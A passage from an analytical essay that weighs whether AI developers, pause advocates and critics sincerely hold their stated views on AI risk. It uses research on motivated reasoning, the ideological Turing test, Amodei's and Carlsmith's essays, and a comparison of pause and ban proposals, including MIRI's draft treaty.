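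Kayser-Bril's argument, however, is mainly about politicians, and the experiments did not study lawmaking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result for individuals but leaving open how the warnings affect political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on politicians. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow that there could be some trade-offs.

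Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but readers can look up the bills themselves. His examples come from the United States and Kayser-Bril's from Brussels, so both could be right about the places they describe.

All of this evidence concerns the effect of the warnings and can't reveal the motive behind them, because a company might try to distract the public and fail, and an honest scientist might distract a parliament without meaning to. But the experiments do weaken the common inference from a distracted public to a plan to distract it, since Hoes and Gilardi looked for the distraction and did not find it.

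### Bootleggers and Baptists

Even if Sacks could prove that Anthropic would profit from a safety law, he would not have shown that its warnings are false, or even that Clark doesn't believe them. The economist Bruce Yandle explained why in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had joined the government some years earlier expecting to teach regulators about costs. But many of them already knew a good deal of economics, and companies sometimes feared that he would get rid of expensive rules.

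Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, compared this with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their legal competitors for the day. The laws also suited officials because they were easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often when there is a real public concern, as there was about alcohol. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he reports that economists and lawyers have since used the idea to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

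The Baptists were sincere even though a bootlegger was on their side, and his support doesn't show that Sunday drinking was harmless. Similarly, an AI company may want licences because they would keep out competitors, while a retired scientist wants them because he is frightened. The company's support doesn't weaken the scientist's argument.

The idea is harder to apply when one person is both Baptist and bootlegger, as Amodei may be. The details of a rule can help, because Baptists and bootleggers want the same law but not quite the same clauses. Only a Baptist, for example, would want the police to chase bootleggers on Sundays. An AI company that cares about safety should accept inspections of its own models, and should not object if small firms that pose no danger are exempt from the paperwork. Reporters who want to know which motive is stronger could look at which clauses the company's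 lobbyists fight over.

Opponents of regulation form the same kind of alliance. LeCun says he fears that a few companies will control AI. Investors who do not share that fear may oppose the same bill because complying with it would cost them money.

### How an interest can shape an honest belief

The explanation "sincere but shaped by interest" may look like a polite way of calling somebody a liar. Experiments on bargaining suggest that it describes something real. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, put 98 business students into pairs and assigned one of each pair at random to be the plaintiff in a lawsuit and the other the defendant. The plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case, and then guessed how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded. (The answer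 was $30,560.)

In the 26 pairs who went straight on to negotiate, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. The researchers rewarded accurate guesses, so the students had no reason to exaggerate. They seem to have believed what they wrote, to their own disadvantage. Each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, which lowered their course grades, yet 35 per cent of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour.

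Roles and interests also affect people's ideas of fairness. In an older experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work and asked what ten hours' work deserved. Participants who had supposedly worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, while those who had supposedly worked the seven said $30.29. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively, so people can be biased without making anything up.

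The plaintiffs were chosen at random, so their role must have caused the difference, but people don't end up at AI companies at random. Someone who already fears AI may join Anthropic because of that fear, and someone who thinks the fear is silly may start a company that ignores it. If Anthropic's staff turn out to be more frightened of AI than other engineers, that alone doesn't show that their jobs made them so.

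The most convenient belief for a safety-minded developer is that AI is dangerous and that the developer is the right company to build it. The belief that AI is too dangerous to build would put the company out of business, and the belief that AI is perfectly safe would leave it with nothing special to offer. An analyst who suspects motivated reasoning should therefore look most closely at the claim that this company is the right one to build AI. For a pause advocate, the convenient belief might be that nothing short of a halt could work. For a sceptic who has spent ten years predicting that the technology would stall, it might be that each new success doesn't really count.

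People can partly correct the bias by listing the weaknesses in their own case. When Babcock and colleagues asked 23 other pairs to do this before negotiating, the gap between their guesses shrank to $4,676, small enough to be due to chance, and only 4 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they thought it would affect their opponent but not them. Someone who can state the best objections to their own view has therefore done more to earn trust than someone who only admits to having an interest.

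People may not be able to report what has influenced them even when they try. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind our judgements. In their best-known demonstration, passers-by compared articles of clothing laid out in a row and strongly favoured the one on the far right. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the researchers asked why, everyone gave reasons other than the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

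Philosophers still argue about what this shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that the usual interpretation is wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal, and so doesn't justify distrusting introspection in general. It is enough here that a shopper can know which stockings she prefers and be wrong about why. Clark likewise knows better than anyone whether he is afraid, but he may know little more than an outsider about whether his job contributed to the fear. If he denied that it did, he would be sincere, but his denial would be weak evidence.

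### Reasons that a setting accepts

The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that people mostly give motives when somebody questions their conduct, and that they draw them from the reasons their setting accepts. Each setting has its own *vocabulary of motive*. Senators will accept "public safety" as a reason for building AI, shareholders want to hear about growth, and for fellow researchers it may be enough that the problem is interesting.

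One executive could sincerely give all three answers in the same week. We would expect someone with mixed motives to give different reasons to different audiences, so a reporter who finds these differences hasn't yet shown that anyone lied. The differences become serious when the statements can't all be true, for example if the executive tells senators that the next model may be uncontrollable but tells shareholders that it carries no unusual risk.

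Mills thought that stated motives can affect what people do. People consider beforehand how they would justify an act, and may not go ahead if they can't think of a justification that others would accept. A company that has talked about safety for ten years has given its employees a reason they can use in meetings to object to a release. Mills also thought that someone who acts a part for long enough may become what he at first only pretended to be. An executive who began talking about danger to impress investors could be frightened by now. "He never believed it" and "he believes it" would then both be partly right, because they would describe different years.

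## What AI developers say they want, and how to model it

Judging whether a developer is sincere first requires an accurate account of what that developer claims to want. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a standard for such accounts, the *ideological Turing test*, in a post on Econlib (2011). Someone who rejects a view passes the test if the people who hold it can't tell him from one of themselves. By this standard, an outsider's account of why people work at Anthropic should read to Anthropic's staff as if a colleague had written it.

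### Running the test

Caplan wanted to take the ideological Turing test live, in a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. The test can also be done in writing. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people defend their own side or the opposite one, some in debate and some in writing, to see whether this made them less hostile to the other side.

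An easy way for an analyst to test whether she understands developers' motives is to write 200 words in the first person on why she works at Anthropic, mix them with five answers from people who do work there, and ask other employees to pick out the fake. They would find it one time in six by guessing. She should also ask which phrase gave her away, so she knows what to fix.

She needs the real answers for comparison, since members of a group don't always recognise each other's views. On Econlib, Caplan describes a 1972 study in which hawks and doves wrote statements for both sides. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawkish statements written by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 written by hawks.

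She can't judge her own accuracy either. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half of them were lying. Another 746 people tried to spot the liars, for a bonus, and did no better than chance. The writers' predictions of how well they would do were unrelated to how well they did. Trying harder to imagine the other person's view doesn't seem to help. According to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley reported 25 experiments in 2018 in which people who tried to take another person's perspective judged that person no more accurately, though sometimes more confidently, while asking the person did help.

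Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used a different pass mark in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 people in Britain for reasons on both sides of Brexit, veganism or Covid vaccines, and 1,200 others rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason passed if believers agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with each other's. Between 54 and 71 per cent of the reasons people gave for the side they opposed passed. However, the researchers had removed sarcasm and insults before the rating. One participant wrote that opponents of the vaccine were "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person statement about becoming magnetic.

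Descriptions of AI developers often fail because of the part that Brand and colleagues took out. Quartz reported that Amodei delivered a warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* calls one of his essays a "screed" and says that he presents himself as "the adult in the room". Any Anthropic employee would recognise that an outsider wrote these descriptions. The venture capital is real and belongs in a good description, but an employee would probably say that training a competitive model costs billions and the money has to come from somewhere.

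Passing the test shows that the analyst can reproduce a view, but not whether the view is correct or who believes it. Brand and colleagues say that a test of mimicry can't establish what the mimic really thinks. If an ordinary Democrat can pass for a Republican after a few minutes' work, an AI executive with years of practice can certainly pass for someone who is worried about AI. A moving essay about danger is therefore poor evidence that its writer is afraid. The test also won't detect interests that people who hold the view haven't noticed in themselves, so the analyst has to add those separately.

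Passing may make the analyst fairer, but the evidence for this is thin. In Brand and colleagues' veganism group, 70 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. Those figures use a simpler pass mark than the one described above, which gives 58 and 56 per cent.

### What the developers say

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the fullest published account of what a developer hopes for. He guesses that AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He hopes this progress will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, end most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan. He says the details will almost certainly prove wrong.

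His argument matters more for the test than his list does. He thinks biology advances through a few discoveries, roughly one major one a year, made by a small number of unusually able people, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He expects that millions of tireless researchers as good as the best human ones would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He thinks a hundred times as fast may be possible but is less confident of it, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. An employee would notice that a critic who summarises this as "AI will magically cure cancer" has left out those limits.

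Hassabis puts scientific understanding first. His plan to solve intelligence and then everything else uses AI as a research tool, and he can cite AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. OpenAI's 2018 Charter states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also makes the unusual promise that the company will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first.

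Other developers say they want something different. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in 2025 that he wants to give everybody a "personal superintelligence" to pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand the universe, and has argued that a sufficiently curious AI would keep humanity around because people are interesting. A description of developers' motives that people at Anthropic would accept would probably be rejected at Meta, where Zuckerberg presents control by a few cautious companies as part of what he wants to avoid.

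Another stated goal is to keep ahead of China and other authoritarian states. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies all stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he could see no way to persuade them to stop. He wants to deny them advanced chips for a few years so that democracies can use their lead to build AI more carefully and still finish first. This would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his interest and his stated reason both favour the policy.

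Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought it had major problems but found it "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said and done before. For example, Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", and in 2026 that it had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. This belief supports another stated goal, particularly at Anthropic, of being the careful builder of something that is coming anyway.

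Developers talked like this before there was much money in AGI. In 2017 Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, published a survey of 45 projects trying to build it. Most were academic or corporate. The academic ones tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, and the corporate ones tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity. When Baum repeated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, they found 72 active projects.

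Both surveys are dated, since they came before ChatGPT and several of today's leading companies. They do show that developers didn't invent the language of benefiting humanity to calm regulators in 2023. But Baum was recording stated reasons, and Mills would have predicted the split between universities and companies, since he thought that different reasons are acceptable in different settings.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

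A common objection is that Amodei must not believe his own warnings, because nobody who thought a product might kill everyone would keep making it.

The objection assumes that people would be safer if he stopped, and he denies this. In his January essay he writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Whether he is right depends on two quantities that nobody has measured, but invented numbers make the disagreement clearer.

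Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 25 per cent if a certain company stays out of AI, which is the top of the range Amodei has given. If the company takes part, its safer practices cut the chance by 5 percentage points. Its engineers might find a way to detect dangerous behaviour, say, and rivals might copy it. But taking part also gives the rivals someone else to beat, so they hurry and test less, which adds *r* points. The chance of catastrophe is then

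25 − 5 + *r* = 20 + *r* per cent.

Taking part helps only if *r* is below 5. If *r* is 2, taking part lowers the chance to 22 per cent, so a frightened person has a good reason to build. If *r* is 8, it raises the chance to 28 per cent, and the same person should not build.

A developer can therefore believe the warnings and still keep building, as long as he also believes that *r* is small. Suppose this argument would persuade 60 per cent of executives who believe the warnings to keep building, and 95 per cent of those who don't believe them would keep building anyway. An executive who doesn't believe the warnings is then only about 1.6 times as likely to keep building as one who does, so the decision to keep building is only weak evidence of insincerity.

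The calculation leaves out the benefits. Someone who expects AI to end most cancer might accept a somewhat higher chance of disaster to get the cures sooner, though many people would object to his making that choice for them. This reason is weaker for a developer who also thinks that AI is inevitable, because if others would build it nearly as fast, one more company would bring the cures forward only a little. Amodei more or less says this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explains that he usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can still change the risks. So on his own account, Anthropic's existence is justified mainly because it makes AI safer, and the five points matter more to his case than the cures do.

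### The beliefs that carry the argument

A developer who thinks he should build AI because it may kill us has to believe that someone else would otherwise build it about as soon, and less carefully. He has to believe that his company's care will influence other companies, since that care can't by itself prevent a disaster at a careless one. He also has to believe that he isn't speeding up the race much.

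These beliefs are all convenient, because giving up any of them could mean closing the company or finding another job. Geoffrey Hinton seems to have felt this. When he left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

The beliefs are also in tension. A company that makes little difference to the speed of AI because its rivals are just as good may make little difference to safety for the same reason. For them all to be true, the company has to be influential enough to change how rivals test their models, but not so influential that they rush to catch up with it. This is possible, because rivals can easily copy a published safety method, and a company could publish its safety research while keeping the rest secret. But a company usually needs good products to get rivals to follow its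 example, and good products also frighten rivals into hurrying. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google brought out a competing chatbot within months.

A small bias would be enough to reverse the answer. Suppose a company's staff put the safety gain at 5 percentage points and the added danger from racing at 2, so they think they are lowering the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 22 per cent. If the true figures are 3 and 4, they are raising it to 26 per cent. Babcock's business students disagreed proportionally far more about the value of a motorcycle accident claim, even though they had all read the same 27 pages. Nobody has comparable evidence that settles the value of *r*.

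When several companies each make this calculation, they can also do harm that none of them intends. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with AGI, and a version of "better us than them" appears in OpenAI's early internal emails. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, then founded xAI. Each founder thought the existing companies weren't careful enough, but they can't all have been the most careful.

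Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. A careful company enters and cuts the risk by 5 points but adds 4 through racing, which leaves it at 24 per cent. A second company then enters, thinking the first is reckless and expecting to cut the risk by 5 points itself. But the first company is nearly as careful, so the second cuts the risk by only 1 point and adds another 4 through racing. The chance of catastrophe is now 27 per cent, higher than if neither company had existed, though both founders may have been sincere.

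Amodei argues that stopping alone achieves nothing, because rivals would carry on, and that stopping together isn't realistic, because nobody could make China comply. A developer who accepts only the first claim should want a binding limit on every company, including his own, since that would end the race he is caught in. In January Amodei proposed the milder measures of chip controls abroad and a common legal framework for companies in democracies, and called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". His September 2026 essay, however, asks the industry to slow down. A developer who says he builds only because of the race but opposes every rule that would slow everyone equally is much harder to believe.

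Another reply is that the company would stop if the situation changed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied the risks of AI for a large charitable funder, explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models. He thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race on its own at some point. A commenter on the essay asked what would have to happen first, and quoted an answer that Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, had given in an interview.

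Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it would try to. He would not stop just because a model became very capable. If he wasn't sure about either condition, his decision would depend on what stopping would accomplish, since governments and rivals might take the announcement seriously or might laugh at "those crazy safety doomers" and carry on.

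The reply is reasonable, but the unclear case is also the most likely one, and the decision there would depend on a political guess. The people making that guess would have the most to lose from stopping, and they would be making it when the company was worth the most. Karnofsky has at least named a condition that outsiders could recognise. A developer who can't describe any evidence that would make him stop is using "better us than others" as an excuse, whether or not he realises it.

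### Money, status, power and curiosity

Developers admit to other motives as well, some more readily than others.

Amodei describes money as a trap for the whole industry. AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", he writes, so the people who stand to profit make even simple restraints hard to impose. He doesn't object to people making a lot of money in normal conditions, but he worries about private fortunes in the trillions. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

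Carlsmith's new employer pays him partly in shares, and a reader asked why someone whose judgement might one day count against releasing a model should own any. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to donate some of the money, but he also mentioned security, freedom, helping his family and maybe having children. He would keep the shares for now and reconsider later. He says that his altruistic and selfish reasons both count, which is about as clear an admission of mixed motives as an analyst is likely to find.

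Employees who plan to give their money away still have a financial interest in the company's success. According to another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Anthropic matches its earlier employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. An employee who cares only about fighting malaria would then have a generous motive, but at least as much reason as a greedy colleague to want the share price to rise.

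An Anthropic employee who holds shares told Carlsmith's readers that the shares' value contributed a "tiny tiny fraction" to his biases. He was more worried about being influenced by his friends, a secure job with high status, and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He may be right about himself, and his point about friends and status is a useful correction for critics who look only at money. It also applies to pause advocates and sceptics, whose friends may influence them too.

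People in AI seldom say they want power, but they do say they can't trust anyone else with it. Musk told Tesla's investors in 2025 that he would not be comfortable building an army of robots unless he had a strong influence over the company, in case somebody later threw him out. He may have been thinking of safety, but a person who simply wanted control would say the same, and only Musk's conduct after he got it could show which motive he had. Amodei finds it off-putting when leaders of AI companies talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He is criticizing other people in the industry, whom he knows better than most of their critics do.

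Curiosity gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because it isn't seen as wrongdoing. In 2015, while working at Google, Hinton told the *New Yorker* that he could give the usual arguments for his research, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Musk said in July 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Curiosity predicts different behaviour from greed. A curious researcher might accept a pay cut to stay near the best computers, and might happily publish a discovery that her employer would rather keep secret. But she would find it hard to stop, even if she had nothing to lose by stopping.

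People at Anthropic might accept a description of their motives that went roughly like this invented example: "Somebody is going to build this in the next few years, and I'd rather it was people who are scared of it. I'm not certain we're helping. I have friends who think I should quit, and some weeks they nearly persuade me. It's also the most interesting work I've ever done, and the pay is ridiculous." Critics usually mention only the pay, which the company usually leaves out.

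### Staff and leaders

Carlsmith and Amodei both work for Anthropic and published their essays within three months of each other, but their views clearly differ. Apart from his job, Carlsmith's position is nearly that of a pause advocate. He puts the chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's future in double digits, close to Amodei's figure, but says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He would support the right kind of worldwide ban on building superintelligence until people understand much better how to build it safely.

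Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to a reader who asked why Carlsmith hadn't. He had held back because of the clause about public support, but said he might still sign. Another reader complained that many of Anthropic's staff seem to share Carlsmith's views, but that those views don't appear to guide the company's lobbying.

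The gap doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere. He could agree with Carlsmith about the danger but disagree about whether a ban would work. Leaders also have to answer to investors and governments, and as Carlsmith points out, they have much more equity than other employees and much more influence over what the company does. A chief executive who publicly calls his company's plan inadequate may have to explain himself to shareholders, so his statements would differ in strength from an engineer's even if their beliefs were identical.

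There are reasons to be cautious about staff essays too. Carlsmith showed his to Anthropic's communications team before he published it, though he was speaking only for himself. Employees who write long essays about their doubts are probably not typical of their colleagues, and people with stronger doubts may already have left. Still, Anthropic would seem to gain little by letting a new employee say publicly that it has no adequate plan, unless its managers value a reputation for candour very highly. The essay is decent evidence that Carlsmith means what he says about the risk, but much weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do, because he doesn't make that decision.

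## What pause advocates want, and why they sign

Most people who call for a pause do so by signing a statement that somebody else wrote. In 2023 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some signatories why they had signed, and many of the answers had little to do with the text. Critics, however, often assume that every signatory believes the whole text.

### The letter of March 2023

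The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies would not. Its reasons were that machines might flood the media with propaganda, take people's jobs, replace humanity or escape its control, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to take these risks.

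Few signatories had any say in this wording. The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter with advice from AI researchers and the heads of other non-profits, and that everyone else first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute also acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, and that pranksters had added some false names.

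For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, choosing the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Some did like the idea of a pause, including the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who wanted to give everybody "a chance to breathe".

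They shared a belief that AI was moving too fast. Several blamed competition, not the people building AI, and hoped the letter would make it easier for companies to slow down. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. An executive who wants to delay a product can point to such a letter to make the delay look less like weakness. Others were trying to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

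Many also wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave predictably, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, wanted to persuade even one more person to take the risk seriously. Koppel does fear extinction and thinks nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there is even a 1 per cent chance that it would wipe out humanity.

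Most of the others did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who wanted to deal with present dangers. The signatories talked about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies, and most of those interviewed mentioned job losses. Winfield was angry about the treatment of poorly paid content moderators. People with these concerns did not necessarily want milder rules. Despite his objections to the letter, Vardi raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

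The study can't show how common each view was. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for an MIT course, and it was not peer reviewed. They don't say exactly how many respondents feared extinction. If 30 of the 37 did not, the share without that fear among all 143 people they emailed could be anywhere from 21 to 95 per cent, depending on what the other 106 thought. The institute had also approached the early signatories personally, so they may have differed from the tens of thousands who signed later. The respondents answered after critics had attacked the letter as science fiction, so some may have wanted to distance themselves from its more alarming passages.

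The individual statements are more reliable than the proportions, because every interviewee read and approved how the paper presented them. Some experts signed a letter about losing control of civilisation while worrying mainly about something else, so a signature is weak evidence of any particular belief. Suppose the institute invites 1,000 experts, of whom 200 mainly fear extinction and 800 mainly fear other things. If 60 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second sign, the letter gets 120 signatures from people who mainly fear extinction and 200 from people who don't. A signature then raises the chance that an expert mainly fears extinction from 20 per cent to about 38 per cent, but most signers still mainly fear other things.

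Refusing to sign is no better evidence of someone's views than signing. Zvi notes that Yudkowsky, who is probably more frightened than most of the signatories, would not sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Soares agreed that the letter was too weak but signed it as a first step. Gary Marcus also signed, although he is one of the best-known AI sceptics.

### What the groups have asked for since

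Groups called pause advocates now ask for very different things. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement between the United States and China that MIRI first published in November 2025. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, is at the mild end.

| Statement | What it asks for | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
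| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No condition set, but companies should use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts oversee |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | A worldwide stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No fixed term | People know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
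| MIRI, November 2025 | A ban on superintelligence, large training runs and some research | No fixed term, with a review every three years | No set test, but the governments could amend the agreement or withdraw |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for developing ways to control the pace of automated AI research | No slowdown requested yet | Not applicable |

MIRI's proposal is the strictest. It would ban any AI training run that needs more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times as many. Anyone with more than 16 top-grade AI chips, 16 of which cost about $500,000, would have to move them to monitored buildings. AI for medical diagnosis or running factories could continue. As a last resort, governments could attack a site where someone was building superintelligence.

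PauseAI set its limit at 10²⁵ operations in 2024. By February 2025 it had dropped GPT-4 from its main demand and was asking for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. In the 2024 version, however, PauseAI accepted that nobody may ever find out how to make such systems safe, and said that in that case nobody should ever train them. A critic who calls this a ban is correctly describing one possible outcome, but cannot fairly accuse PauseAI of hiding an outcome it stated openly.

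The *Statement on Superintelligence* has collected 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. It is hard to think of a hidden motive they would all share. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own poll found 64 per cent of people in favour and 5 per cent content with things as they are. But the statement doesn't specify how much public support would be enough, or who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

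*Pacing the Frontier* is the easiest statement to misread. Its signatories include Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They ask the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, instead reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Fortune (2026) called the statement's language careful and slightly vague.

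The statement's vagueness helped it attract people who disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted to create *common knowledge*, meaning that people know others share their concern and know that the others know it too.

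In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi explains that people could sign without thinking it was time to slow down, and without accepting any particular view of the danger. He also says the letter proves that many employees are "terrified", which doesn't fit well with his first claim. Because a calm person could sign the letter as easily as a frightened one, we can't tell from the signatures how many signatories are frightened. Gao's comment is much better evidence of fear than his signature is.

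### Extinction, jobs, power and democracy

An analyst can tell which fear matters most to a group by asking what would satisfy the group. If researchers proved that superintelligence would always obey its owners, someone who feared only that AI would escape human control could stop campaigning. Someone worried about jobs would have more reason to worry, because companies would use the proven system everywhere, and someone worried about power would still want to know who the owners were.

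MIRI's case is mainly about the risk of human extinction. The preamble of its agreement gives reducing that risk as the main purpose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins with governments alarmed by the prospect of "the deaths of all people". If MIRI's researchers came to believe the proof, they would lose most of their reason for the agreement.

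PauseAI says that even safe superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country to control. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security as concerns alongside extinction, and it would demand public support even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Carlsmith supports the right kind of ban but hesitated over that demand, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether the public should have a veto.

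PauseAI also mixes its reasons, which a reader of one of its campaigns might miss. Its 2024 proposal supports a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, on the grounds that this would help with copyright problems, reduce inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. It lists the ban among measures that "effectively slow down" AI. A musician at a copyright rally may care only about being paid, while the PauseAI member beside her mainly wants to delay superintelligence. Both reasons can be sincere, and PauseAI discloses its own on its website, but a politician should ask which reason a campaigner would give up first.

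People concerned about power may also deeply distrust the companies. Fight for the Future is a digital rights group that has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare. In its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer says that people can't really trust anything the industry's "self-interested billionaires" say, but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She wants strict rules that hold companies to account for harm they have already done and prevent future harm.

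### Billionaires and believers

According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks claims that the public's distrust of AI came from a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires in effective altruism. They supposedly include Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has traced more than $1 billion in donations to work on existential risk from AI, according to Fortune. Much of the money behind these organisations came from a few people, among them Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Moskovitz mainly finances, was helping to pay more than a dozen AI advisers in congressional offices, government agencies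 and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is also a large funder of Tarbell, according to *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* in The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, and readers are entitled to know this because Tarbell pays reporters to cover AI at outlets such as NBC News and the *Guardian*.

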